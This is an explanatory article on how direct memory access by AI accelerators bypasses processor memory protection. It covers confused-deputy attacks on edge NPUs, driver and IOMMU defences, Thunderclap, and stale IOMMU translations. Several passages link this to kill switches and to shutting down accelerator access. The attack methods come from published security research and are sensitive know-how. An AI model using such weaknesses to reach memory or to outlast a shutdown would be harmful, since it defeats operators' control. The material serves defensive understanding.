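# How direct memory access on AI accelerators affects software permissions and kill switches

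## How an AI chip reads and writes memory without the processor

An accelerator is a chip, or a block within a larger chip, built for the arithmetic used in artificial intelligence. The graphics processing unit (GPU) is the most common kind in data centres. Others include Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) and the neural processing units (NPUs) in phones and laptops. An accelerator works alongside the machine's general-purpose processor, which runs the operating system and ordinary programs. The accelerator gets most of its data by direct memory access (DMA), reading and writing memory itself without the processor handling each transfer.

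An operating system such as Linux or Windows sets which memory each program may read or change, but the hardware that enforces those settings is inside the processor and checks the processor's own requests. An accelerator's requests take another route, and whether anything checks them depends on the hardware the machine's designers put on that route and how software configures it. A kill switch, which lets someone outside an AI workload stop it on command, depends on the same hardware and configuration if it relies on the operating system's permissions.

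### Privilege levels and page tables

A processor runs code in one of two modes. *Mechanism*, a chapter of an operating systems textbook by Arpaci-Dusseau, explains that applications run in user mode, where they lack full access to the hardware. The kernel, the core of the operating system, runs in kernel mode and has access to everything. An application that needs the kernel to do something, such as open a file, makes a system call, which uses a special instruction to switch the processor into kernel mode and jump to an entry point the kernel set in advance. If user-mode code tries to run a protected instruction directly, the instruction fails and the kernel takes over, an event that a University of Virginia course text calls a fault.

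Memory protection depends on the same division. Programs use virtual addresses, and the memory management unit (MMU), a part of the processor, converts them to physical addresses using a page table, which also records what access the kernel allows. Another University of Virginia text describes the steps. The MMU splits the virtual address into a page number and a position within that page; pages are usually 4 kilobytes long. It looks up the page number in the table and finds a physical page number and permission bits, which specify whether code may read, write to or execute the page, and whether user-mode code may access it at all. If the bits allow the access, the request goes to memory. If they do not, the MMU raises a fault, and the kernel either repairs the table or kills the program.

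With pages of 4,096 bytes, for example, virtual address 20,500 is byte 20 of page 5. If the page table maps page 5 to physical page 900, the request goes to physical address 3,686,420. A second program can use the same virtual address, but it has its own page table, so the MMU will send its request to a different physical address or refuse it.

The MMU does this at least once for every instruction, because the processor has to fetch the instruction from memory. The scheme is secure because only kernel-mode code can change the page table and every memory access by the processor goes through it. Timing differences can still leak some information between programs. The page table is stored in ordinary memory, so anything that can write to physical memory without going through the MMU can also, in principle, rewrite the permissions.

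### Why devices have direct memory access

The processor controls a device through a few registers, small storage cells for status, commands and data. Hardware often gives these registers their own memory addresses, so the processor can reach the device with an ordinary write to the right address. In the simplest scheme, programmed I/O, the processor also copies the data to the device this way, one word at a time. *I/O Devices* (Arpaci-Dusseau) notes that this wastes processor time, because the processor can do nothing else while it copies. With direct memory access (DMA), the operating system tells a DMA engine where the data are, how much to copy and where to send them, then does other work. When the transfer finishes, the engine raises an interrupt, a signal that makes the processor pause and run a piece of kernel code.

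DMA saves processor time for a disk, but it is close to a necessity for an AI accelerator because of how language models generate text. They produce one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. The chip does only about two arithmetic operations per byte it reads, according to *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026).

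*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) uses a standard formula in which throughput cannot exceed the smaller of *P* and *B* × *I*, where *P* is the chip's peak arithmetic rate, *B* is its memory bandwidth and *I* is the number of operations per byte read. NVIDIA's B200 GPU can do roughly 2,250 trillion operations a second and read its memory at 8 terabytes a second, so a workload would need about 280 operations per byte to keep the arithmetic units busy. At two operations per byte, the formula gives 16 trillion operations a second, less than 1 per cent of the peak. Serving many users together helps because one pass over the weights serves all of them, but each conversation has its own stored working data, which the chip must reread for every token.

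A model with 70 billion parameters occupies 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. The B200 needs at least 17.5 milliseconds to read that much, which limits a single conversation to about 57 tokens a second, however fast the arithmetic is. A processor core copying 64 bytes per cycle at 4 billion cycles a second would supply data at about a thirtieth of the B200's rate. Copying also takes energy. Patel and Singh give 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for fetching 64 bits from off-chip memory, compared with a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation on the chip. The pressure on designers is growing because memory bandwidth improves more slowly than arithmetic speed, as *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) notes.

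Operating systems still treat accelerators as peripherals. In the conventional method, the processor copies an application's data into a reserved region that the accelerator can reach, then copies the results back. *Operating System Support for Accelerators as First-Class Compute Elements in Heterogeneous Systems* (Shahidzadeh and Shannon, 2026) reports that communication on a small experimental system became up to 260 times faster when the accelerator worked on the application's data in place. Earlier designs cited in the paper achieved speedups of about 3 and 13 times. All of these gains come from giving the device more direct access to the memory that programs use.

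### One inference job, step by step

An application reaches the accelerator through a driver, which is software, partly in the kernel, that sets up the device and passes work to it. *AMD NPU* (Santan, 2024) describes how Linux runs a job on the NPU in AMD's laptop chips. Combined with Linux's general rules for DMA, that description lets us trace the path of one inference job, meaning one run of a trained model on one input.

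1. The application fills its buffers. It writes the input, perhaps a photograph or a prompt, into one stretch of memory and sets aside another for the output. These are ordinary processor writes, and the MMU checks each of them.

2. The driver maps the buffers for the device. The application has only virtual addresses, which are no use to the device because DMA "doesn't go through the CPU virtual memory system", as Miller, Henderson and Jelinek, in *Dynamic DMA mapping Guide*, put it. The driver therefore asks the kernel for an address that the device can use. On simple machines this is the physical address. On many others it is a separate device address, which an IOMMU (hardware that applies page tables to requests from devices) will translate later. Any check at this step is in kernel software, and it happens once, before the device has read anything.

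3. The application writes a command buffer, a block of memory with the instructions and addresses that the accelerator is to work on. For AMD's NPU it contains pointers to the input, the output and a further buffer of device instructions. The MMU checks that the application may write to the command buffer. It does not check the pointers, because to the processor they are just data. Only the driver's code, or hardware further along the path, can do that.

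4. A register write starts the device. The driver passes the command through a mailbox, a set of registers and small buffers that the processor and the NPU share. The MMU checks that the code writing to the mailbox has access to it. Where the job will read and write plays no part in that check.

5. The device fetches its data and computes. Firmware, the software on the NPU's own small processor, executes the device instructions, and these set off DMA transfers between main memory and the chip. The processor's MMU is no longer involved. On AMD's NPU, each request carries a tag, called a PASID, that ties it to the memory of one application. On a machine with no hardware of this kind in the path, nothing checks the addresses.

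6. The device writes the results into the output buffer, again by DMA and with the same check as before, or the same lack of one. It then raises an interrupt, and the driver wakes the application, which reads the output through the MMU in the usual way. Miller and colleagues tell driver writers to remove each mapping as soon as the transfer is over, since a mapping left in place leaves the memory open to the device.

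The checks in steps 2 and 3 cover what the software submits, while a check in step 5 covers what the device does. This difference matters in practice on AMD's NPU, because the application copies the device instructions, including those that trigger DMA, into a 64-megabyte buffer that it can write to directly, and Santan's sequence has no step in which the driver inspects them. The protection therefore has to come from the tag and the hardware that acts on it.

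AMD's GPUs can reduce the driver's role further. By default, the driver still receives and schedules every command buffer, which the Linux kernel documentation labels the "legacy" approach. The newer alternative, described in the documentation's *User Mode Queues*, gives each application its own queue. The kernel should validate the queue's addresses when the application creates it. After that, the application writes commands directly into the queue and starts the work by writing to a "doorbell", a device register that the kernel has made accessible to it. The GPU can also submit work to itself. The driver still maintains the GPU's page tables, but it no longer handles individual jobs, so it has no opportunity to inspect them.

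Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a check at step 5 in *End-to-End Implementation of IOMMU-Based DMA Isolation*. They ran image-recognition models on NVDLA, an open accelerator design, which fetched its inputs and model parameters entirely by DMA. When they put an IOMMU in the path and deliberately left out a mapping, the hardware blocked the access and reported it to the operating system.

### Shared memory and separate memory

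The damage a stray request could do depends partly on where the accelerator's data is stored. AMD's NPU shares main memory with the processor. It has only 2.5 to 4 megabytes of shared working memory on the chip, while Mistral 7B, a fairly small language model, takes up 14.6 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Nearly all of such a model's data therefore has to come from main memory, which also holds the kernel, its page tables and the data of every other program.

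A discrete GPU is a separate component with its own memory. NVIDIA lists its Rubin GPU with 288 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes a second. A discrete GPU normally reaches the memory of the host, the machine it is plugged into, over PCI Express (PCIe), the standard connection for internal devices. Rubin's PCIe link carries up to 256 gigabytes a second, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Rubin makes inference a rack problem*. Rubin could read the 140-gigabyte model from its own memory in about 7 milliseconds, but the same read over PCIe would take more than half a second. Operators therefore keep the weights in GPU memory where they can, and use the link mainly for commands, inputs and results. The difference in speed is smaller in systems that join Rubin to NVIDIA's own processor through a dedicated link, which carries 1.8 terabytes a second.

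The host still needs to check a device's memory requests when the device has its own memory. Markettos, Rothwell and colleagues (2019) explain in *Thunderclap* that PCIe allows the device and the host each to issue memory requests to the other. A device with unrestricted DMA can read or overwrite the kernel's own data structures. Even a small volume of traffic is a risk, because changing a permission bit in a page table takes only one small write. A discrete GPU's memory also needs protection, because several applications may have data there at once. The page tables that keep their data apart are separate from the processor's.

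### The confused deputy

An AI accelerator can become what computer scientists call a confused deputy: a component with wide access that someone without that access induces to use it on their behalf. The accelerator takes memory addresses from an application, then uses its own access to reach them. The term comes from Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, who describes a compiler (a program that translates source code) that had permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user named that file as the place to put debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it. The operating system allowed this because it checked the compiler's permissions, not the user's. Hardy explains that the compiler had "authority stemming from two sources", the user and its own licence, and no way to state which one it was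 using for a given write. Danduri and Machiry (2026), in *Speed Kills*, found attacks of this type feasible on six of the seven edge AI accelerators they examined.

In slides for a talk on that work, Danduri describes jobs on an NPU as running with "No OS protections". That is accurate for a chip with no check between it and main memory, but too broad for a design like AMD's, where the tag limits each job to one application's memory. MITRE's *TID-107*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to embedded devices, also describes unauthorised DMA as a particular danger where restrictions on what a device can reach are insufficient. A careful driver can reject bad addresses before a job starts, but that check doesn't cover addresses that the device computes or the application changes afterwards. The operating system's permissions apply to every request the processor makes, but they apply to a device's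 requests only if other hardware between the device and memory enforces them.

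## How an application can borrow an accelerator's memory access

In May 2026, Danduri and Machiry published *Speed Kills*, which they describe as the first in-depth study of confused deputy attacks through AI accelerators. It covers seven edge accelerators, chips that run AI models inside everyday and industrial devices instead of in a data centre. The chips came from Google, NVIDIA, Hailo, Texas Instruments, NXP, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Rockchip, and all but one were vulnerable.

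The affected accelerators are in more than 128 system-on-chip designs and more than 100 million devices. A system-on-chip puts a processor, an accelerator and other components on one piece of silicon. The device figure includes every device with an affected accelerator, whether or not anyone has attacked it.

### How the researchers tested the chips

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026), a paper on how authority passes between programs and AI agents, reduces the confused deputy to four conditions: the user lacks a privilege, the deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy uses the privilege as a result. If the user is an application and the deputy is an accelerator, a working operating system guarantees the first condition, and any application allowed to use the accelerator meets the third. The other two vary by chip. The second depends on how much memory the accelerator can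 reach, and the fourth on whether anything stops it when an application's commands point to memory the application has no right to access.

The answers are scattered across the driver, the libraries applications use and the chip itself, and some vendors keep part of that code closed. Danduri and Machiry built a framework called DeputyHunt to collect them. It combines static analysis, which examines code without running it, and dynamic analysis, which observes a running system, with help from a large language model. In general, static analysis can show which checks a driver contains, while dynamic analysis can show which commands and addresses reach the chip, even when the code that produced them is closed. The researchers then used this information to determine whether an attack was feasible on each accelerator.

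Danduri has also demonstrated a working exploit, in a talk that follows NXP's software from the application down to the chip. This is stronger evidence than showing that an attack is feasible. The vendors acknowledged the findings, and the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities lists the problem as CVE-2025-66425. But the problem results from design decisions that are hard to reverse in devices already sold.

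### One page table for every application

The slides for the *Speed Kills* talk explain how the system sets up a job. When the driver finds an NPU, it builds a page table for it in memory and writes the table's location into the NPU's registers, so the NPU has its own address translation. Before an application runs a model, the driver adds entries to the table for the application's input and output buffers. It also gives the application direct access to a reserved stretch of memory, where its runtime library builds the command buffer. The application then makes a system call to submit the commands.

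The weakness is that the NPU has one page table for all processes (running programs, each with its own memory). The entries do not record which process they belong to, and the NPU has no record of which process sent a command. When a command contains an address, the NPU can check whether the table has an entry for it, but not whether that entry belongs to the application that sent the command.

Take two applications, a photo editor and a messaging program, which both use the NPU. The photo editor has a picture in physical page 900, and the messaging program has a private message in physical page 1,300. On the processor, each program has its own page table, and the photo editor's table has no entry for page 1,300. In the NPU's table, the driver has mapped device page 40 to physical page 900 for the photo editor, and device page 41 to physical page 1,300 for the messaging program. The photo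 editor can try to read each page by either route:

| Photo editor's request | Table that applies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Processor reads its own picture (page 900) | Photo editor's own table | Allowed |
| Processor reads the message (page 1,300) | Photo editor's own table, which has no entry for the page | Refused |
| NPU reads its own picture (device page 40) | Shared device table | Allowed |
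| NPU reads the message (device page 41) | Shared device table, which has the messaging program's entry | Allowed |

In the last row, every component works as its designers intended. The NPU finds a valid entry, reads the message and writes the result to the photo editor's output buffer. If the command names device page 41 as the output location, the NPU overwrites the message instead.

The messaging program in this example had used the NPU, but some drivers also expose programs that never have. These drivers use flat mappings, which put a whole region of memory into the device's table at once, including the kernel's memory if it is in that region. Danduri attributes this second decision to the pursuit of speed. A flat mapping saves the driver from updating the table for every job, but it can expose far more memory than a job requires. The talk's sample job identifies the subject of a picture.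 Its input is 224 by 224 pixels with three one-byte colour values each, or 150,528 bytes, which fits in 37 pages of 4 kilobytes. Its output is 1,001 scores, which fit in one more page. A flat mapping of a single gigabyte covers 262,144 pages.

In the design that Danduri describes, the application builds the command buffers in memory that it shares with the kernel and the NPU. The kernel submits the buffers without checking the addresses inside, so it does not catch a bad address at this stage. The design also improves speed, because each trip through the kernel takes time.

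Keeping kernel memory out of the device's table would prevent the most damaging attacks but leave applications exposed to one another. Danduri says that even then "there will always be cross-process contamination", which is right for a chip with one table and unchecked commands but too strong for a design with per-application tags, like AMD's NPU. The abstract of *Speed Kills* does not name the accelerator that resisted. By the definition above, a chip could resist if it had a separate table for each application, if an IOMMU confined each job to its own application's memory, or if the driver checked every address.

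### What happens to sandboxes and file permissions

An app sandbox limits what a program's process can do. The kernel refuses system calls that the app has no permission to make, and the app's page table has no entries for other programs' private memory. These limits still work on a device whose NPU has a shared table, but they don't apply to memory that the app reaches by submitting jobs to the NPU. Permission to use the NPU therefore includes, in practice, access to everything in the shared table, although it appears to allow only arithmetic.

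File permissions have a related weakness. The kernel checks them when a program opens a file. Once a program has read the file, Linux usually keeps a copy in memory to avoid reading the disk again, and that physical memory has no record of who may read it. If the device's table covers the copy, an NPU job could read a file that its application had no permission to open, or change what other programs see when they read it. Disk encryption would not help, because the copy in memory is normally decrypted. This attack is an inference from how operating systems work, and Danduri and Machiry provide evidence only for the memory access it would need.

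An attacker must already be running code on the device. Danduri considers both an application that is malicious from the start and a legitimate one that an attacker takes over. The exploit in the *Speed Kills* talk needed to corrupt only four bytes of the application's stack, the memory where a program keeps temporary data. Sandbox designers assume that attackers will sometimes take over an application, and they count on the sandbox to contain the damage.

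The practical risk therefore varies with the device. A camera that runs one AI program can block every other program from using the NPU with little loss of function, although anyone who compromises that program could still reach the rest of memory. On a phone, many apps from different developers may use the NPU, so the same restriction would disable features that people use.

### Checking addresses while the job runs

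Danduri and Machiry propose a defence they call on-demand validation. The talk outlines a fix of this type. Before the accelerator's firmware reads or writes physical memory, it sends a request to the main processor to confirm that the region is valid for the current command. The kernel can check this because it can identify the process that submitted the command and has that process's page table. In the example above, the kernel would find that the photo editor is not allowed to access page 1,300, and the NPU would abandon the read.

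This supplies the missing link between a command and its sender, but at the price of extra communication with the processor, which direct memory access was meant to avoid. The researchers measured the cost in gem5-SALAM, a simulator for computer systems with accelerators, and reported an average of about 15 per cent more running time. Results for ten of the workloads in *Speed Kills* vary widely:

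| Workload | Added running time |
|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 0.56% |
| LeNet, an early image-recognition network (three tests) | 1.34%, 3.53% and 6.13% |
| Merge sort | 2.75% |
| Molecular dynamics (two tests) | 3.8% and 5.41% |
| Fourier transform | 15.71% |
| Graph search | 20.91% |
| MobileNetV2, an image-recognition network for phones | 47.46% |

Half of these figures are below 4 per cent, but the highest is for MobileNetV2, which is probably the closest of the ten to what people run on edge devices today. If a device took 20 milliseconds to process an image without the defence, it would take about 29.5 milliseconds with it, and its maximum rate would fall from 50 images a second to 34. That might still be fast enough for a security camera, but a vendor that chose flat mappings to save a few microseconds per job is unlikely to accept the slowdown willingly.

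The spread probably reflects how much arithmetic each program does for each new piece of memory it accesses. Matrix multiplication can use each number many times after fetching it, so the checks take up a small share of the time. A graph search reads scattered memory locations and does little work on each. Some of MobileNetV2's many thin layers also do relatively little arithmetic per value.

None of the ten workloads is a language model, and the overhead for one is hard to predict. Text generation does too little arithmetic per byte to hide the delay from frequent checks, but a model's weights can occupy large contiguous blocks, so a single check could cover many reads. The overhead would depend heavily on how large a region each check can approve.

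The defence also relies on the firmware to send the request every time and follow the answer, so an attacker who controlled the firmware could bypass it. The kernel can't give the page to another program until the access is over, because its answer would no longer be correct. Hardware beside the accelerator that stored each task's permissions could avoid the repeated requests to the processor, but it would require a new chip.

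### Checking commands before the job starts

Danduri's other proposal is for the driver to examine each command buffer and reject bad addresses before it submits the job. Linux already does this for Arm's Ethos-U65 and U85, two small NPUs for embedded devices. Herring (2025), in *Add Arm Ethos-U NPU driver*, writes that the hardware "can read and write anywhere in memory without h/w bounds checks" and has neither an MMU nor an external IOMMU. A job is a single stream of commands that refer to up to eight memory regions, and the hardware doesn't limit the size of these regions. The driver therefore has to check the memory the commands use against the buffers the kernel has allocated to the application. Herring likens the approach to the Linux driver for VC4, the graphics processor in early Raspberry Pi computers.

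This approach has advantages over on-demand validation. The driver checks each job only once, so the accelerator runs at full speed after that. The chip and its firmware don't need to change, so a vendor can protect devices already in use with a software update. For a small NPU with a simple command format, this may be the only practical protection.

The drawback is that the driver has to understand every command that can access memory and get every calculation right. *Validate SRAM size on submit* (Herring, May 2026) corrected an omission in the Ethos-U driver. The driver checked most memory regions against the size of the buffer attached to them, but the region for SRAM, a small fast memory, had no buffer attached, and the driver did not check it. The application supplied an SRAM size with the job, but as Herring notes, "an evil userspace could lie about the size". The corrected driver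 uses the real size of the SRAM.

Developers repaired several other checks in the same driver in 2026. One fix dealt with an overflow in the code that calculates addresses from commands, and another corrected how the driver validates a type of arithmetic instruction. A third applied to machines where SRAM setup had failed. Before the fix, the driver still recorded an SRAM size on those machines, so jobs could use a region starting at physical address zero.

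An omission in the driver's code is less dangerous when the hardware uses a page table. If the driver fails to add an entry, the hardware blocks the access, and the programmer soon notices that a legitimate job has failed. On a chip like the Ethos-U, an access succeeds when the driver doesn't check its address, and ordinary use may never reveal the mistake.

Closed software also makes it harder for the kernel driver to check command buffers. Danduri says vendors might have to open the code that builds the buffers and show where every address sits in them. To stop an application from changing the commands after the check, the driver would usually copy them into memory that the application can't write to, then check the copy. That adds back some of the work that the shared buffers saved. On-demand validation would also cover addresses that the chip computes as it runs.

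Checking commands in the driver seems like the better choice for a chip with a simple, documented command format, because it adds little overhead and needs no new hardware. The case for checking the actual memory requests is stronger when the format is complex or closed.

### How this differs from an ordinary driver bug

NPU drivers also have ordinary programming errors, and vendors regularly publish advisories about them. In November 2025, Intel (2025) disclosed three errors in its NPU drivers, all found by its own employees. Two could let a local user make the system unavailable. In the third, the driver failed to clear sensitive data from a resource before reusing it, which could expose the data to someone else. Intel fixed the errors in a newer driver.

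A February advisory from Intel (2026) covered three faulty condition checks in firmware. One, which Xingkai Wang of Zhejiang University reported, could again deny service to other users. Another could let an ordinary user gain privileges and corrupt some data, though Intel rated its severity 2.0 out of 10. Updated drivers fixed these as well. In May, Intel (2026) disclosed more vulnerabilities of the same broad types.

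Two more entries followed in August, and each lists every version of its driver as affected. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-20786* (2026) records an out-of-bounds read, in which software reads past the end of the memory meant for it. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-20908* (2026) records a race in the Windows driver, in which a value can change after the driver checks it but before the driver uses it. Approving a command buffer that can still change is the same general type of error.

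In each of these cases, a programmer left out a check that the design required or wrote it wrongly, and correcting the code restores the intended behaviour. On a chip that shares one page table among all applications and doesn't check commands, the attack would work even if the driver had no programming errors. To fix this, the vendor has to add a check that the design never included and accept any loss of speed.

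Whether a flaw is an ordinary bug affects how it is repaired, but is a poor guide to how serious the attack is. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-23099* describes an ordinary bug in Samsung's NPU driver, which trusted a count supplied by an application without checking that it had allocated enough memory. The driver could therefore write past its allocation into other kernel memory. A third-party Android app with no special privileges could trigger this from inside its sandbox. The driver is also a confused deputy under the definition in *Proof-of-Continuity*, which does not depend on implementation details, because it used its access to kernel memory on behalf of an app that had none.

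Samsung released a patch in June 2025, about six months after STAR Labs reported the bug, and had to correct only one driver. The faults that Danduri and Machiry found affect six accelerators with different drivers and command formats, so no single patch can fix them all. An up-to-date NPU driver is therefore weak evidence that applications on a device are safe from one another. Better evidence would be a separate device page table for each application, or a documented check on every address that the accelerator uses.

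## How the IOMMU limits what a device can reach

An IOMMU sits between devices and main memory, and it can give each device, or each application on a device, its own page table. It applies the same rules to every request, whether a malicious application, faulty firmware or an ordinary job caused it. It can therefore limit both an NPU that an application misuses and a device that is itself hostile.

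Chip designers originally built IOMMUs to let virtual machines use real devices directly, not for security, as Rothwell (2019) explains in *Exploitation from malicious PCI Express peripherals*. A virtual machine keeps the same memory for a long time, so its device tables seldom change. To protect itself from its own devices, however, an operating system has to grant access before each transfer and withdraw it afterwards. Fast network cards can require millions of these changes a second, according to Markuze, Morrison and Tsafrir (2016) in *True IOMMU Protection from DMA Attacks*. Some of the IOMMU's best-known weaknesses come from attempts to reduce the overhead of these changes.

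### One request from start to finish

Suppose an NPU sends a request to write a result to byte 20 of device page 40, where the driver has mapped an application's output buffer. The request includes the device's identity, the address and whether the operation is a read or a write.

The IOMMU first uses the device's identity to find the right page table. On PCIe, the identity is a 16-bit number, which allows 65,536 devices, each with its own table. The number is weak proof of which device sent the request. Markettos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a malicious device used a network card's number to place false packets in memory.

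A request may also carry a PASID, the per-application tag that AMD's NPU uses. In Microsoft's *IoMmu model*, the tag lets a GPU use the same page table as the process it is working for. Without a tag, the request identifies only the device, so the IOMMU can keep an NPU out of the kernel's memory but cannot distinguish the photo editor's jobs from the messaging program's.

The IOMMU then translates the address using the table, which usually has four levels. Each level covers a smaller range of addresses than the one before, so a full lookup can take four reads from memory. Here, the last level maps device page 40 to physical page 900 and holds the permission bits, which allow reading, writing or both. If they allow writing, the request goes to physical address 3,686,420.

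The IOMMU then stores the result in a small cache called the IOTLB (input/output translation lookaside buffer). The next request for the same page can use the cached result instead of the page table in memory. If the kernel changes the table, it also has to make the IOMMU discard the cached copy.

If the table has no entry for the page, or the entry doesn't allow the operation, the IOMMU blocks the request and reports a fault to the operating system, which may not act on it. In one of the attacks that Markettos and colleagues carried out on macOS, the malicious device filled the system log with these faults, but the operating system ignored them and the attack succeeded.

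### Strict, lazy and pass-through modes

An active IOMMU does not necessarily restrict anything. Linux has three main modes, and the differences between them are large:

| Mode | What a device can reach | When access ends |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Pages the driver has mapped for it | As soon as the driver unmaps them |
| Lazy | Pages the driver has mapped for it, plus some it has recently unmapped | At the next batch of cache removals |
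| Pass-through | All of memory | Never |

In pass-through mode, the IOMMU maps each device address to the physical address with the same number. The IOMMU is on, and a firmware menu may list it as enabled, but the device has the same access to memory as it would without an IOMMU. Administrators choose this mode for speed.

In a copy of the kernel's configuration file that Google stored in August 2026, lazy mode is the default on x86 processors (the Intel and AMD family) and IBM's s390 mainframes. Strict mode is the default on everything else, including Arm. Murphy, in *iommu*, a note attached to a change in that file, attributes the difference to history. Lazy mode became the default in the Intel and AMD drivers in 2008, and when developers switch to a stricter default, users ask why their devices have slowed down. Most Arm systems originally supported only strict mode, and Murphy did not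 think it worth weakening a default that users might be relying on.

### Thunderclap and the operating systems of 2019

By the mid-2000s, attackers were using DMA to take over computers through external ports. Those attacks sent raw memory requests, which a working IOMMU blocked. Apple turned the IOMMU on by default in macOS in 2012, and many security researchers considered the problem solved.

Markettos and colleagues tested that belief with Thunderclap, a device built on a reprogrammable chip. It behaved as a complete, working Intel network card, so the operating system loaded a driver for it and granted it memory in the usual way. The researchers could then look for anything useful in the memory that the device had permission to access. Where an operating system left the IOMMU off by default, they turned it on if they could before testing. The results, published in 2019, differed widely:

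| System | Use of the IOMMU | What the device achieved | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 7, 8.1, and 10 Home and Pro | None | Full access to memory | Microsoft announced Kernel DMA Protection in 2018, covering Thunderbolt devices on new machines |
| Windows 10 Enterprise | Only with an optional security feature; one table for all devices | Access to almost all memory outside a protected container | As above |
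| macOS | On by default; one table for all devices | Read private network traffic and ran programs with full administrator rights | Apple scrambled the kernel pointers that the attack had altered |
| FreeBSD | Off by default; one table per device | Made the kernel run code of the attacker's choice | The project did not count malicious devices among the threats it responds to |
| Linux | Off by default in the versions tested; one table per device | Read private network traffic and, on some hardware, bypassed the IOMMU | Intel's developers turned the IOMMU on for Thunderbolt ports and disabled the feature behind the bypass |

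The macOS design had much the same weakness as the NPUs in *Speed Kills*. All devices shared one table, so memory that the kernel opened for one was open to the rest. FreeBSD and Linux gave each device a separate table, which removed that problem, but the attacks still worked because each table exposed more memory than its device needed.

These findings describe software that is now many years old, and the researchers had already spent two years working with vendors on fixes. Thunderclap also assumed a hostile device, whereas most attacks on an AI accelerator would start with an application. But an attacker who took over an accelerator's firmware would control a hostile device without plugging anything in.

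### What Linux and Windows do now

Neither Linux's general configuration file nor Microsoft's main documents on DMA remapping (Windows' name for address translation by the IOMMU) set a separate default for NPUs. Linux applies its general rule to both GPUs and NPUs, so an internal accelerator gets lazy mode on an x86 machine and strict mode on an Arm machine, provided that the machine has an IOMMU in the accelerator's path and Linux is using it. An administrator can override the mode at boot, and IOMMU drivers can make exceptions for particular devices, so the only reliable way to know the mode is to check the running machine. The setting makes no difference for an NPU like Arm's Ethos-U, which has no IOMMU.

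Linux always uses strict mode for devices it classifies as untrusted. The kernel also copies their data through separate memory called bounce buffers, so that no other data shares a page with it. Untrusted devices are usually those on external ports. A GPU or NPU inside the case normally counts as trusted, even if every application on the machine can send it commands.

Windows makes a similar distinction. Microsoft's *Kernel DMA Protection* describes a feature that protects ports such as Thunderbolt and USB4 and is enabled automatically where the firmware supports it. If an external device's driver doesn't support remapping, Windows by default blocks the device until someone signs in or unlocks the screen. The device then keeps working until someone unplugs it or restarts the machine, even if the user locks the screen again. This protects an unattended laptop well but has little bearing on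 an accelerator soldered to the board.

Windows has separate rules for GPUs. In Windows 10, GPU isolation was on by default only on PCs that ran Microsoft's Edge browser in a protected container, according to Microsoft's *IOMMU-based GPU isolation*. Windows 11 version 22H2 introduced a newer system, described in Microsoft's *IOMMU DMA remapping*. A discrete GPU must support remapping to be certified for that version, but support is optional, though recommended, for a GPU built into the processor.

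Certification is weaker evidence of protection than it appears, because Windows can still choose pass-through for a GPU that supports remapping. Many GPUs can only use addresses up to 1 terabyte, and Microsoft added remapping mainly to let them work in servers with more memory than that. Microsoft writes that remapping "offers little value" to integrated GPUs because they can already reach all physical memory, but from a security point of view that access is a reason to restrict them.

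Microsoft's documentation is also inconsistent. *Enabling DMA remapping for device drivers* states that graphics drivers don't support remapping at all, but the graphics documentation explains the feature in detail. The statement is probably out of date, or applies only to the general method by which drivers opt in. Drivers for other PCIe devices, which could include an NPU, can use that method. If a driver doesn't specify a preference, Windows decides whether to use remapping.

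### Protection by whole pages

An IOMMU grants access in whole pages, and the smallest page is normally 4,096 bytes. If the driver maps a 1,500-byte buffer, enough for a standard network packet, the device can also reach the other 2,596 bytes of the page, whatever they contain.

The rest of a page that a device can reach often holds sensitive data, because kernels save memory by packing small items together. Markettos and colleagues found that Linux was giving network cards buffers of 2,048 bytes, half a page each. The other half sometimes held unrelated kernel data, including a table of functions that the kernel calls to rewrite network addresses. The card had permission to write to the whole page, so it could have replaced an entry in the table with one that sent traffic elsewhere.

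AI workloads tend to use larger buffers, which expose proportionately less neighbouring memory. The 150,528-byte image in the *Speed Kills* talk fills 36 pages and three-quarters of another, so if it starts on a page boundary, only 1,024 bytes of the last page are left over. But a job also needs small items such as command buffers and status records, which have the same problem as network packets. Giving every small buffer its own page would solve this but waste memory, since a 1,500-byte buffer would leave 63 per cent of its page unused.

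Designers have a performance incentive to use larger pages. Markettos and colleagues recorded the memory addresses that real devices used and found that a GPU's requests ranged over much more of memory than a network card's, in small scattered blocks. They cite an IOTLB with 64 entries, which covers 256 kilobytes with 4-kilobyte pages. A GPU that ranges more widely will repeatedly make the IOMMU redo its lookups. Pages of 2 megabytes would raise the coverage to 128 megabytes, but the kernel could then expose no less than 2 megabytes of memory at a time.

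### Permissions that outlast their removal

Withdrawing access takes longer than granting it because the IOMMU has to discard the cached translation. *IOMMU Deferred Invalidation Vulnerability* (Rajapaksha, Delshadtehrani et al., 2024) reports an average of 2,548 processor cycles per removal on an Intel server and 6,968 on an AMD server, or about 1.1 and 2.5 microseconds. On a 200-gigabit-per-second network link, throughput was 198 gigabits per second in lazy mode, which delays discarding translations, and 140 in strict mode, which discards them immediately.

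Lazy mode is faster because Linux removes cache entries in batches, every 10 milliseconds or once more than 256 removals are waiting. Until then, a device can still use a cached entry to reach memory that the page table no longer lets it access. An operator who revokes an accelerator's memory access during a shutdown has to allow for this delay.

A PCIe 5.0 connection of the width that GPUs use carries about 63 gigabytes a second in each direction, so a device could transfer at most about 630 megabytes in 10 milliseconds. The amount of memory at risk is usually much smaller. If each removal covers one 4-kilobyte page, 256 removals cover only about a megabyte, although each processor core keeps its own list. The old translation must also still be in the cache, and Rajapaksha and colleagues cite a real IOTLB with just 32 entries. Even so, a single leftover page could be enough to cause harm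 if the kernel has since reused it for something important. Markuze and colleagues discovered through a bug in their own software that overwriting a buffer within 10 microseconds of its removal could crash Linux.

Rajapaksha and colleagues went further and used the delay to steal data. After their malicious network card finished with a buffer, the kernel gave the same physical memory to a storage device. The card then read the storage device's data through its old translation. The kernel had updated the page table correctly, but the IOMMU used the old translation, which was still in its cache. The researchers ran the attack on an emulated computer whose IOTLB had 1,024 entries, which makes it easier for an old translation to stay cached. They expect that a device could keep one in a smaller cache by using it regularly, but they did not test this on physical hardware.

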